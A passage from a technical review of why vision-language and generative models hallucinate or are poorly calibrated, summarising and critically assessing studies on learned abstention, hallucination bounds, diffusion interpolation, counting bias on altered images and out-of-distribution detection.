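P = α × P(hidden states) + (1 − α) × P(token scores)

For the 3B model, α is 0.5. If the hidden states give 0.30 and the token scores give 0.60, P is 0.45, which is below 0.5, so the system inserts U. The model then writes its reasoning and reply with that token already in place.

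Training has to make the decision clear and make the model follow it. One penalty applies unless the correct token's score is at least 1 higher than the other's. If U is correct and leads A by only 0.4, the penalty is 0.6. A second penalty applies unless the correct reply is sufficiently more probable after the right token than after the wrong one. Without it, the model could write U and then answer anyway.

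On VAD-R's test questions, the 3B model trained without either penalty correctly chose whether to answer or abstain 73.0% of the time. Adding either penalty alone raised this to about 78%, and adding both raised it to 86.33%. With only the penalty on the token scores, the model's reply contradicted the token in 11% of cases, compared with less than 1% with both penalties.

The original 3B model made the right choice 56.67% of the time, barely better than always answering, which scores 50%. The 7B model improved from 59.33% to 88.67%. Scores on three ordinary visual question answering tests changed by less than one point.

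He and Chen also tried training the hidden states from direct answering to resemble those from the judging prompt. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.66 points, apparently because it changed the final choice only indirectly. A model can also abstain correctly but give the wrong reason. An older method that detects unanswerable questions and inserts a fixed apology correctly chose whether to answer 81.3% of the time with the 3B model. But only 26.0% of its responses had the right content, because the untrained model often invented a reason for the apology.

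Little of Rep2Act's gain carried over to other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original 3B model | Rep2Act | Best constant policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-R | 56.7% | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| TUBench | 53.3% | 56.8% | 51.1% (always answer) |
| UNK-VQA | 50.6% | 55.4% | 53.8% (always abstain) |

The last column follows from the number of answerable and unanswerable questions in each benchmark. On UNK-VQA, Rep2Act scored only 1.6 points higher than a program that declines every question. Its estimates of whether a question was answerable had an AUROC of 0.57 on TUBench and 0.58 on UNK-VQA, so the problem was mostly in those estimates rather than in how Rep2Act turned them into replies.

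He and Chen nevertheless describe the transfer as strong, pointing out that Rep2Act beat GPT-4o on TUBench by 53.3% to 52.2%. This comparison uses the benchmark's own prompts and the F1 score for unanswerable questions, which combines how many of them the model identifies with how often its abstentions are right. F1 can reward frequent abstention. The old LLaVA-v1.5-13B scored 59.2% on the table questions while making the right choice less than half the time. GPT-4o made the right choice more often than Rep2Act, 66.7% of the time compared with 64.9%.

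### Steering with a few features

Rep2Act retrains the model, whereas *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) steers it with a handful of features, without retraining. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as the sum of a few directions, chosen here from a list of 32,768. Some of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts or behaviours.

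To find features related to abstention, Hasanov and colleagues built a set of multiple-choice questions about images, each with an "Unanswerable" option. They made questions unanswerable by swapping the picture, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the correct option. From the cases that LLaVA-1.6 handled correctly, they picked three features that were more active when the model abstained and three that were more active when it answered.

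Dr. No adds the abstention features to the prompt's hidden states and subtracts the answering features. A gate strengthens this steering when the abstention features are already active, so ordinary questions are affected less. The steering adds about 1% to the running time.

The table compares it with the best of six methods that withhold answers when an uncertainty score crosses a threshold. The UNK-VQA figure is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions and accuracy on unanswerable ones. The other rows come from MM-UPD, where a pair counts as correct only if the model answers the solvable version and abstains on the unsolvable one.

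| Why the question is unanswerable | No steering | Dr. No | Best uncertainty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various reasons (UNK-VQA) | 35.2% | 38.7% | 37.3% |
| The image does not fit the question | 53.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| The options do not fit the question | 37.2% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| The correct option is missing | 24.6% | 30.2% | 41.3% |

Dr. No always improved on the unsteered model, but it beat the uncertainty methods in only two of the four rows. It was furthest behind them when the correct option was missing. There, the image and the question fit together, and the model has to detect that none of the options matches. Hasanov and colleagues attribute the failure to features that mainly detect mismatches, although their training set also contained questions with the correct option removed.

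Even on UNK-VQA, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 50.3% on unanswerable questions but fell from 37.5% to 31.5% on answerable ones. Steering with ordinary hidden states, without the autoencoder, reached 38.2% overall, so the sparse features added only half a point, compared with about three to six points on MM-UPD. A prompt that told the model to decline when necessary made it decline far too often on UNK-VQA, raising accuracy to 93.8% on unanswerable questions but cutting it to 6.1% on answerable ones.

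One feature at layer 24 separated abstention from answering almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998), but Hasanov and colleagues measured this on the same questions they used to find features. They had also kept only unanswerable questions on which the model chose "Unanswerable" and answerable questions on which it chose the right answer. A feature that only tracked which kind of option the model was about to pick would therefore score just as well, without detecting missing evidence.

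Dr. No had similarly mixed results on questions without images. With Qwen3.5-2B, it raised the harmonic mean on mathematical problems from 71.1% to 77.6%, compared with 76.1% for the best uncertainty method. On MuSiQue, where the model must combine facts from several passages, a simple baseline did better. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the missing evidence becomes apparent only after several steps of reasoning, which is too late for features read at the end of the prompt.

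### A missing fact is harder to detect

All these image and video tests label a question as answerable or unanswerable based only on the evidence supplied, so a sharp photograph of a rare beetle counts as answerable even if the model has never learned the species' name. Even a probe that detected missing evidence perfectly would not flag this question, and the model could still confidently give the wrong name.

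Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions. Detecting that a fact is missing from a model would require labels specific to that model, like those Song and colleagues obtained from repeated answers. The probe would then have to work on topics outside its training set. Otherwise it might only detect that a question is about beetles, a topic the model often gets wrong, without distinguishing species the model has learned from those it hasn't.

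The internal signal for a missing fact may also be of a different kind. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work on text models that found circuits for recognising familiar entities and linked hallucinations to these circuits misfiring. On that account, the model fails because its internal signal wrongly marks a name as familiar, so making better use of that signal would not help.

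## Why can pretraining make a model generalise too far?

Pretraining can make a model generalise too far because it supplies real text and pictures but almost nothing labelled as false or impossible. The model has to infer where a pattern stops from what the data leaves out, and it often continues the pattern past that point. Its probabilities may still be accurate. Many language models are well calibrated straight after pretraining, and some kinds of later training make their calibration worse.

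### Learning from valid examples only

Pretraining teaches a generative model to give high probability to its training examples. For a language model, the quantity to minimise is

loss = average of −ln p(x) over all training examples x

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. All the probabilities sum to one, so raising some means lowering others, but the loss contains no separate penalty for giving probability to a falsehood. (Some documents do correct mistakes, but the model learns to predict a correction in the same way as any other text.)

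A model must give some probability to examples it hasn't seen, because the next valid sentence or picture will usually be new. Suppose the training photographs show red cars, blue cars, red buses and thousands of five-fingered hands. A blue bus would be a sensible extension and a six-fingered hand would not, but neither appears in the data, and there are no labels to distinguish them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce some valid ones.

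### From writing answers to judging them

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the training data contain none. They divide all plausible outputs into valid outputs (V) and errors (E), and assume that every training example is valid. Real data contain mistakes, so this assumption makes the model's task easier.

They then set up an imaginary test of judgement. Half the items come from the training distribution and half are random errors, and the task is to say which items are valid. Any generative model can take this test without further training. It accepts an item if it gives that item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem links the two abilities:

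share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × share of test items misjudged − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ is the difference between the share of the model's outputs above the threshold and the share of real examples above it.

The proof covers both ways a model can misjudge an item. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes produce it. If it rejects a valid item, it gives too little probability to something that real text contains. When δ is small, the model produces items below the threshold about as often as they appear in real text. The valid items below the threshold have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of the probability below it must fall on errors.

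Pretraining tends to make δ small. If 80% of real examples but only 70% of the model's outputs were above the threshold, raising all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor would lower the model's loss. Training should find such a simple improvement.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid to wrong replies is 2/364, or about 0.0055. If a model misjudges 20% of the test items and δ is 0.01, its error rate must be at least 2 × 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.01, or about 38%.

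### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are hard to predict because nothing else about a person reveals the date. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of training statements whose subject appears only once. They build on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed.

Suppose a corpus contains ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two town councillors. Two of the ten statements are about people who appear only once, so by Turing's estimate there is a 20% chance that the next statement will be about someone new. The model cannot infer that person's birthday, and a guess will be right one time in 365.

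With N training statements, of which a share s concern a person who appears once, the bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. If s is 20% and δ is zero, 100 million statements give a guaranteed error rate of about 18%. With one million statements, the guarantee drops to about 8%, because the third term allows for bad luck in the sample. But the true rate is probably still close to 20%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a perfectly calibrated method can keep its error rate to roughly s, so the estimate is about as low as such a method can reliably achieve.

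The theorem assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. If users ask about obscure people more often than that, the model will make more errors.

The name of a beetle species is also arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the name can't work it out from even a sharp photograph. But a model that has learned to count can count the dogs in a new photograph, so counting mistakes need another explanation. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly found one. They conclude that DeepSeek-V3 was poorly suited to the task, not that it lacked a fact.

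### A model that abstains need not make errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining, whereas some commentators conclude that it is inevitable in general. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only what they covered and said "I don't know" to everything else.

The bound allows for this through δ. Suppose 90% of the training statements about birthdays give a date and 10% say that the date is unknown. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but in the imaginary test it rejects every correct date and so misjudges 45% of all items. All of its outputs are above the threshold, compared with 10% of the real examples, so δ is 0.90. The lower bound on the error rate is then 0.90 − 0.0055 − 0.90 = −0.0055, which is consistent with a model that makes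 no errors.

Such a model is uncalibrated only in that it no longer reproduces how often people give a date. It could still state accurate confidence in its answers. Pretraining pushes models towards matching those frequencies. Later training can move them away, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this by giving no credit for "I don't know".

### Diffusion models fill the gaps

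Diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise, can generalise too far. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained one to generate single numbers instead of pictures, so they would know which outputs were possible. The 50,000 training numbers formed narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the centres of the two nearest clusters, so the training distribution almost never produces it. Yet when they drew 100 million numbers from the trained model, some fell between the clusters.

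At each step, the network determines which way a noisy value moves. Near the end of the process, a value just below 1.5 should move down towards 1 and a value just above 1.5 should move up towards 2, so the correct function jumps at 1.5. Some values ended up between the clusters because the network learned a smooth curve instead. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact function, no values appeared there.

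More training data and more denoising steps both reduced the share of impossible values. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 made values in the wider gap much rarer. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the model filled gaps only between nearest neighbours.

Their next model generated small black-and-white pictures. Each training picture had three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape appeared half of the time. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated pictures did. The network's internal representation of a picture with two squares lay between its representations of pictures with a single square near the top and pictures with a single square near the bottom. When Aithal and colleagues trained further models on the output of earlier ones, the share of pictures with repeated shapes grew rapidly.

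A similar fault appears in realistic pictures. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background produced some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. Large image generators are known for the same mistake, but this experiment doesn't prove that they make it for the same reason, since their training photographs also contain many partly hidden hands.

The way a picture forms can reveal that it is impossible. At each step, the network implicitly predicts the finished picture. For ordinary pictures this prediction soon settles, while for impossible ones it keeps changing. Aithal and colleagues measured

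instability = average of (prediction at a step − average prediction)²

over a chosen range of steps. On the shapes, a threshold on this measure removed 95% of the impossible pictures and kept 95% of the others. On about 130 hand-labelled pictures of hands, it removed 80% and kept 81%.

The first result is less useful in practice than it sounds. If 50 of 1,000 generated pictures are impossible, the filter removes about 48 of them along with about 48 good ones, so half of the rejected pictures are fine. Aithal and colleagues conclude that diffusion models "know" when they hallucinate. Their evidence supports this for simple data, if "know" means that a signal separates good outputs from bad. But the model does not act on the signal, and nobody would expect the signal to help when a generator confidently draws the wrong mascot.

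Generators also fill gaps when they produce useful new pictures. A user who asks for a blue bus wants the model to combine the colour and the vehicle even if it has only seen them apart. The shape data never showed two squares together, but nothing in the data marked that combination as forbidden.

### Unfamiliar pictures can be more probable

Image models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones, so a low likelihood is not a reliable warning that a picture is unfamiliar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained several types of image model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

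One explanation is that the house numbers vary less from pixel to pixel. When each pixel resembles its neighbours, a model can predict a picture easily even if it wasn't trained on pictures of that subject. Another explanation is that the most probable outcome may be very different from a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but so many sequences have about 60 heads that one of them almost always occurs. A detector that accepts any input with a high probability would therefore accept 100 heads, even though that sequence is not typical.

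This result shows that a model can learn the training distribution well enough to generate convincing pictures and still give no reliable warning when an input comes from a different distribution. It is not evidence that the models would confidently misidentify a house number, because they only assigned probabilities to pictures.

### When the usual answer is wrong

A VLM can extend a pattern too far when it answers questions about familiar objects. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of well-known things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Five leading models of the time correctly identified and counted everything in the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.1% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers described the usual version.

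The models expressed almost no uncertainty. When Vo and colleagues asked each question five times, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave their most common answer 92.8% of the time on average. Their average stated confidence was 91.3%, but their accuracy was 17.9%.

The missing detail was often present inside the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple probe on the vision encoder of a small open VLM to distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals, and the probe was right 95.3% of the time. A probe on the last layer of the language model was still right 89.1% of the time. The whole model was right only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance, because it nearly always answered "four". Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. This probably explains some of the errors, but the model was also right only 65.5% of the time at telling four plain rectangles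 from five, so it was bad at counting even without a familiar object.

Favouring the usual answer can be correct. Suppose one animal photograph in 10,000 shows a fifth leg, and the visual evidence in one photograph is 20 times as likely if the animal has five legs as if it has four. A probe that is right 95% of the time provides evidence of about that strength. The chance of five legs is then only about 0.2%, so "four" is the better answer. A model that weighs evidence this way would be well calibrated on ordinary photographs but almost always wrong on a benchmark of altered ones.

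However, a sensible model would change its answer once it had reason to expect altered pictures. Vo and colleagues tested this by giving two models labelled examples and a warning that the animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. With the warning, o4-mini gave the usual number in just 13% of its answers, so most of its mistakes were other wrong numbers.

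### Do newer models look more carefully?

Two benchmarks repeat the comparison with newer models. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which covers missing parts, counts, logos and medical scans as well as ordinary objects. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduced 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in a small count, such as the number of a rabbit's ears. The table gives accuracy on both versions.

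| Benchmark | Who answered | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriVE-Bench | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| PriVE-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| CounterCount | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| CounterCount | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| CounterCount | Humans | 98.9% | 97.5% |

Gemma 4 31B, the best open model highlighted in CounterCount (Alzahrani et al.), scored 64.6% on altered pictures. In about 77% of their mistakes on these pictures, the 16 models gave the usual number, a pattern that random miscounting would not produce. The models did worse when a part had been removed than when one had been added. For example, they tended to report four legs on a four-legged animal that had lost one.

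Newer models seem to do somewhat better. On Vo and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30.7%, compared with 17.1% for the older models, though Grok-4 scored 17.7%. Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable because the pictures and questions differ, and Sun and colleagues make their test harder by reminding the model of what is usual before asking. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in their main test, but switching it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points. None of these benchmarks includes results for the strongest models of late 2026.

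The effect of model size varies. In Vo and colleagues' test, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual answer 67.9% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter version 52.6%. They suggest that more knowledge leads to more bias. But in CounterCount, larger models were more accurate on altered pictures and gave the usual answer less often in every open model family except Gemma 3.

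Several experiments help locate the cause. In CounterCount, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so recognising the object in the picture must be enough to trigger the usual answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. In Vo and colleagues' test, removing the background raised accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%.

Words can still influence the answer. In Vo and colleagues' test, writing the object's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) gives selected examples in which rewording a caption changes the model's answer for the same picture. In one, a woman holds a mushroom up to a girl, and the model completes the caption with "nose". Based on the words alone, the probability of "nose" was 0.998. Rewording the caption without changing its meaning lowered that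 probability to 0.148, and the model then answered "face".

Giving a model a better view doesn't always help. When Sun and colleagues supplied enlarged or cropped versions of the altered part of a picture, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better, but several open models improved little or got worse. Telling models that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what they saw raised their average accuracy in CounterCount from 49.5% to 53.8%.

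The evidence that pretraining causes these mistakes is indirect. Pretraining is the obvious source of the knowledge that pumas have four legs, but all three benchmarks test finished models and don't compare them with the same models before later training. Vo and colleagues also found a related mistake that doesn't depend on knowledge of a particular object. They invented grids of dots and tally marks in which one cell differed from the pattern, and models often reported that cell as if it fit the pattern.

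### Calibrated before later training

Pretraining does not always produce overconfidence. A base language model, meaning one that has had only pretraining, can be well calibrated, and GPT-4 was an early example. A chart from OpenAI's 2023 report, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, shows that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. After reinforcement learning, they matched much less well.

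A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so it tests only the probability of one token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether calibration extends to the meaning of open answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was correct.

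More than 650 experiments tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of trivia or factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they were right less often.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with an argument much like the one that makes δ small. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer to each of many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its average loss for choosing between that answer and all others is

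−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673. Pretraining should therefore remove this kind of overconfidence, provided the model can easily learn this change.

That condition matters because the model writes its answer one token at a time. To lower the probability of every way of saying "Paris", it must be able to estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up saying "Paris". It doesn't need to know whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left, but they have only partly proved that pretraining finds these improvements.

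Their experiments support the rest of the explanation. They trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's own answers from the question alone. Where this was easy, the model also tended to be well calibrated. On mathematics problems, base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step, because they could not predict which answer the reasoning would produce. The most common answer was nearly always right, but it was often only modestly more frequent than the others.

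The effect of later training on calibration depends on the training objective. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and one trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also learned from preferences between pairs of responses, was much less well calibrated. Imitation uses the same type of loss as pretraining, while preference training does not reward accurate probabilities. Many other models with later training were also overconfident.

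All these experiments used text, so they do not show that a multimodal base model is calibrated on questions about pictures. The vision encoder may lose the relevant detail before it reaches the language model.

### Which form of the claim survives?

Base language models are usually well calibrated on questions similar to their training text, so pretraining by itself does not necessarily make models overconfident. Preference training is a more likely cause of their later overconfidence.

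At the least, pretraining leads models to produce specific answers and pictures that their data do not support. This can happen even when the probabilities are accurate. A base model that assigned every date a probability of 1/365 would be perfectly calibrated about an unknown birthday, but it would still give a single date each time it answered. Kalai and colleagues saw something similar when they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. It gave three different wrong dates, so repeating the question was enough to show that it was guessing.

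Calibration can also be good on average but poor on unusual cases. A model that always predicts four legs for a puma will be right about nearly every photograph of one, so its high confidence fits the training data well. On a rare photograph of a five-legged puma, it will be just as confident but wrong, and asking again will probably produce the same answer. Training does little to correct this because such photographs contribute almost nothing to the average loss.

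## Why does a good representation not bring calibrated confidence?

A representation is the set of numbers a model uses internally to encode an input. It can be good enough for many tasks and still lack the detail that would show that an input is unfamiliar, because training tends to keep only what its own task needs. The later steps that turn a representation into a confidence estimate can also make that estimate much too high, even when the answers stay the same. Pretraining itself often improves calibration, at least on familiar kinds of input.

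### What contrastive learning keeps

Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised pretraining in which a network learns to match different views of the same image. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) explains that many such methods treat every training image as its own class. Software makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it, flipping it or changing its colours. The network turns each copy into a vector. Training pulls the two vectors from the same image together and pushes vectors from different images apart.

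SimCLR, a well-known method of this kind, uses the loss

loss = −ln [exp(s(a, b) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(s(a, k) ÷ τ)]

where a and b are the vectors of two copies of the same photograph, s measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, and τ is a fixed constant. The sum runs over b and the vectors from the other photographs in the batch.

Suppose τ is 0.5, a and b have a similarity of 0.9, and two vectors from other photographs have similarities to a of 0.1 and 0.2. The loss is then 0.37. If the vectors also recorded colour and the software had turned one copy grey, the similarity of a and b might fall to 0.6, which would raise the loss to 0.60. Training therefore discourages the network from encoding colour.

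Ericsson and colleagues found signs of this in 13 self-supervised models. When they reconstructed pictures from the models' features, the colours were less faithful than those from a model trained with labels. They suspect that the heavy colour changes during training cause this, and advise caution when using such features where colour matters.

A representation can also omit a detail that survives every alteration. A woman's smile is the same in both copies of her photograph, so encoding it would not raise the loss. But if her hair and the background are enough to match the copies, encoding the smile would barely help reduce the loss.

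### The label blindness theorem

In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, such an omission makes it impossible to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which they define as inputs whose correct label never appeared in training.

Suppose that pictures of faces vary in only two ways. Each shows one of four people, with one of four expressions: neutral, happy, sad or angry. All 16 combinations are equally common, so knowing who the person is doesn't help you predict the expression. The training task is to recognise the person.

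The theorem assumes that training finds a representation z that keeps everything the task y needs from the picture x, and is otherwise as short as possible. Formally, training minimises

L = I(x; z) − β × I(z; y)

where I(x; z) is the number of bits that z holds about the picture, I(z; y) is the number it holds about the task, and β sets how much the second counts.

Identifying one of four equally likely people takes two bits, and identifying one of four expressions takes two more. A representation that records both has L = 4 − 2β, while one that records only the person has L = 2 − 2β, which is lower for every β. The best representation by this measure therefore gives Anna the same vector whether she is happy or angry. If anger is the unfamiliar expression, a detector that uses only this vector cannot detect it better than chance.

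Leaving angry faces out of the training set doesn't change the resulting representation, because the same four people still appear equally often and the task still requires only their identity. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that selecting training data by a property that is independent of the task cannot make the representation encode that property.

The proof assumes that the features used for the task are strictly independent of those that determine the label. If Anna smiled more often than the others, for example, a record of her identity would carry some information about expression. The proof also assumes complete compression, which real networks may not reach.

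For these less tidy cases, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for predicting a label from a limited amount of information. With seven equally common expressions and no information, the error rate is at least 86%, the same as guessing. Half a bit of information, out of the 2.8 bits needed to identify the expression, lowers this minimum to about 51%. With a modest departure from independence, predictions are therefore no longer certain to be as poor as guessing, though they still may be.

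The theorem rules out a single label-free method that detects every kind of unfamiliar input, because any compression leaves something out. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular method misses a particular kind of input.

### Holding back a quarter of the classes

Yang and colleagues tested several detectors on facial expressions, car models and food dishes. They randomly chose a quarter of the classes in each dataset as unknowns and trained on the rest, repeating this with three splits. The detectors then had to separate test pictures of the known classes from pictures of the unknown ones.

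The supervised baseline was a classifier trained with labels, which treated a picture as unfamiliar if its highest class probability was low. The SimCLR method measured the distance from a picture's vector to nearby vectors from the training set. A third method hid parts of the picture in a checkerboard pattern, used a diffusion model to fill them in, and measured how much the result differed from the original. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

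| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR with nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Diffusion model filling in hidden parts | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN (image-text method) | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

SimCLR was close to chance on faces and cars but somewhat better on food. The supervised classifier was clearly better but still not a reliable detector. On faces, its false-positive rate was 88.2% at the threshold that gave a true-positive rate of 95%.

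CLIPN is based on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, and needed no training on the three datasets. The table shows the version that did best on cars and food. On faces, even the best version reached only 0.587. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to the captions in CLIPN's training data. These often name a car's make and model or a dish, whereas pictures captioned "angry" may show something other than a face, such as a fist. They support this explanation with examples rather than a controlled test, but it fits all three results.

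When the unknowns were the face pictures, which look completely different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, SimCLR detected them with an AUROC of 0.997. Its AUROC was only 0.776 when the unknowns were held-out CIFAR-10 classes, even though these are easy to tell apart by eye. The supervised classifier reached 0.853 on the same task. Testing a detector only on very different pictures can make it look much safer than it is.

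These experiments were small. The networks processed 64-by-64-pixel images, and the cars dataset had only about 8,000 training images for 196 models of car, so some of SimCLR's weakness may come from too little data. The theorem also excludes pretraining that uses labels, which Yang and colleagues take to include CLIP's captions.

Applying the result to large VLMs is therefore an inference. Their vision encoders do not always lose details that captions seldom mention, although that would be reasonable to expect because they often learn from captions. Vo and colleagues' probe could usually detect an animal's fifth leg from a vision encoder's representations, even though captions rarely count legs.

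### What labels can remove

Training with labels can cause the opposite problem. A classifier trained only on slides of colon tissue must tell types of tissue apart, but it never has to recognise that a picture is a tissue slide. If it discards the features that distinguish slides from other pictures, it may confidently name a tissue type when given a handwritten digit. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, December 2025) proves a version of this with the same kind of argument as the label blindness theorem.

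A feature that never varies in the training data carries no information there, so the theorem alone cannot show how a real network will encode pictures from elsewhere. The experiments are more informative. Yang and colleagues used 11 datasets, each covering one narrow domain, such as butterflies, satellite images or playing cards. They held back about a third of the classes in each and also tested pictures from outside the domain.

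In their most useful comparison, they used the same nearest-neighbour detector before and after fine-tuning DINOv2, a network with broad self-supervised pretraining, with labels from the narrow domain. The table gives the average AUROC over ten of the datasets.

| Version of DINOv2 | New classes, same domain | Pictures from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned with labels | 0.758 | 0.910 |
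| Both in sequence | 0.739 | 0.990 |

Fine-tuning made the network better at noticing new classes but worse at noticing pictures unlike the training set. In the combined version, the pretrained network first rejects pictures very unlike the training set, using a threshold that accepts 99% of the training pictures. The fine-tuned network then judges the rest. This preserves most of each network's strength, but it depends on clean training data. In the eleventh dataset, of rocks, outliers such as a marble countertop loosened the threshold so much that the first stage caught far fewer outside pictures.

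The best-known figure from Yang and colleagues' work is a 53% false-positive rate, which the abstract gives for colon-tissue classifiers tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the detailed results, 53% is the average over eight outside datasets, and the rate for MNIST is 38.2%. The rate was only 3.3% for chest X-rays but 96.1% for photographs of textures, so the classifier could detect some kinds of outside image. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure the loss of information directly. A detector can also perform badly because it makes poor use of information that is still there.

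### The case for pretraining

Several studies found that pretraining improves calibration. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, compared image classifiers trained from scratch with ones first trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Pretraining cut the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy from 6.4% to 2.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.3% to 3.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. It also raised the CIFAR-100 classifier's average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar pictures from 0.694 to 0.831.

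This pretraining used labels, so the result is weak evidence about self-supervised pretraining. The classifiers trained from scratch also went through the target data 100 times, while the pretrained ones went through it only 10 or 20 times. Since long training can make a classifier overconfident, the shorter schedule may account for part of the improvement.

Ericsson and colleagues provide better evidence on self-supervision, because all their models had the same architecture and learned from the same ImageNet images. Self-supervised models that did better on ImageNet also tended to be better calibrated on new datasets. Which model was best calibrated depended on how the models were trained after pretraining. When only a simple classifier was trained on top of fixed features, several self-supervised models had a lower calibration error (ECE) than the supervised one, but the supervised model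 was the best calibrated after the entire networks were fine-tuned.

Scale also seems to help. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection...*, fine-tuned 100 pretrained models with 3 million to 600 million parameters. In one test, the models trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches, then classified artworks. ECE tended to fall as the models or their pretraining datasets grew. The study mixes supervised and self-supervised pretraining, so it does not isolate the effect of either. Naganuma and colleagues also warn that a model that has learned nothing can have a low ECE.

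These findings do not contradict the label blindness experiment, because they mostly concern pictures of known classes. Artworks may look unlike the training pictures, but they show the same kinds of object. When a classifier is shown an unfamiliar facial expression, however, none of its options is correct.

The toy faces show that a classifier can be calibrated without a good representation. Suppose a classifier has three labels, neutral, happy and sad, and its representation holds no information about expression. If the three expressions are equally common, it can label every picture "happy" with 33% confidence and be perfectly calibrated, because it will be right a third of the time. If a fifth of the pictures then show anger, its accuracy falls to about 27%, but its confidence stays at 33% because its representation doesn't distinguish anger from the other expressions.

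### Turning CLIP's vectors into confidence

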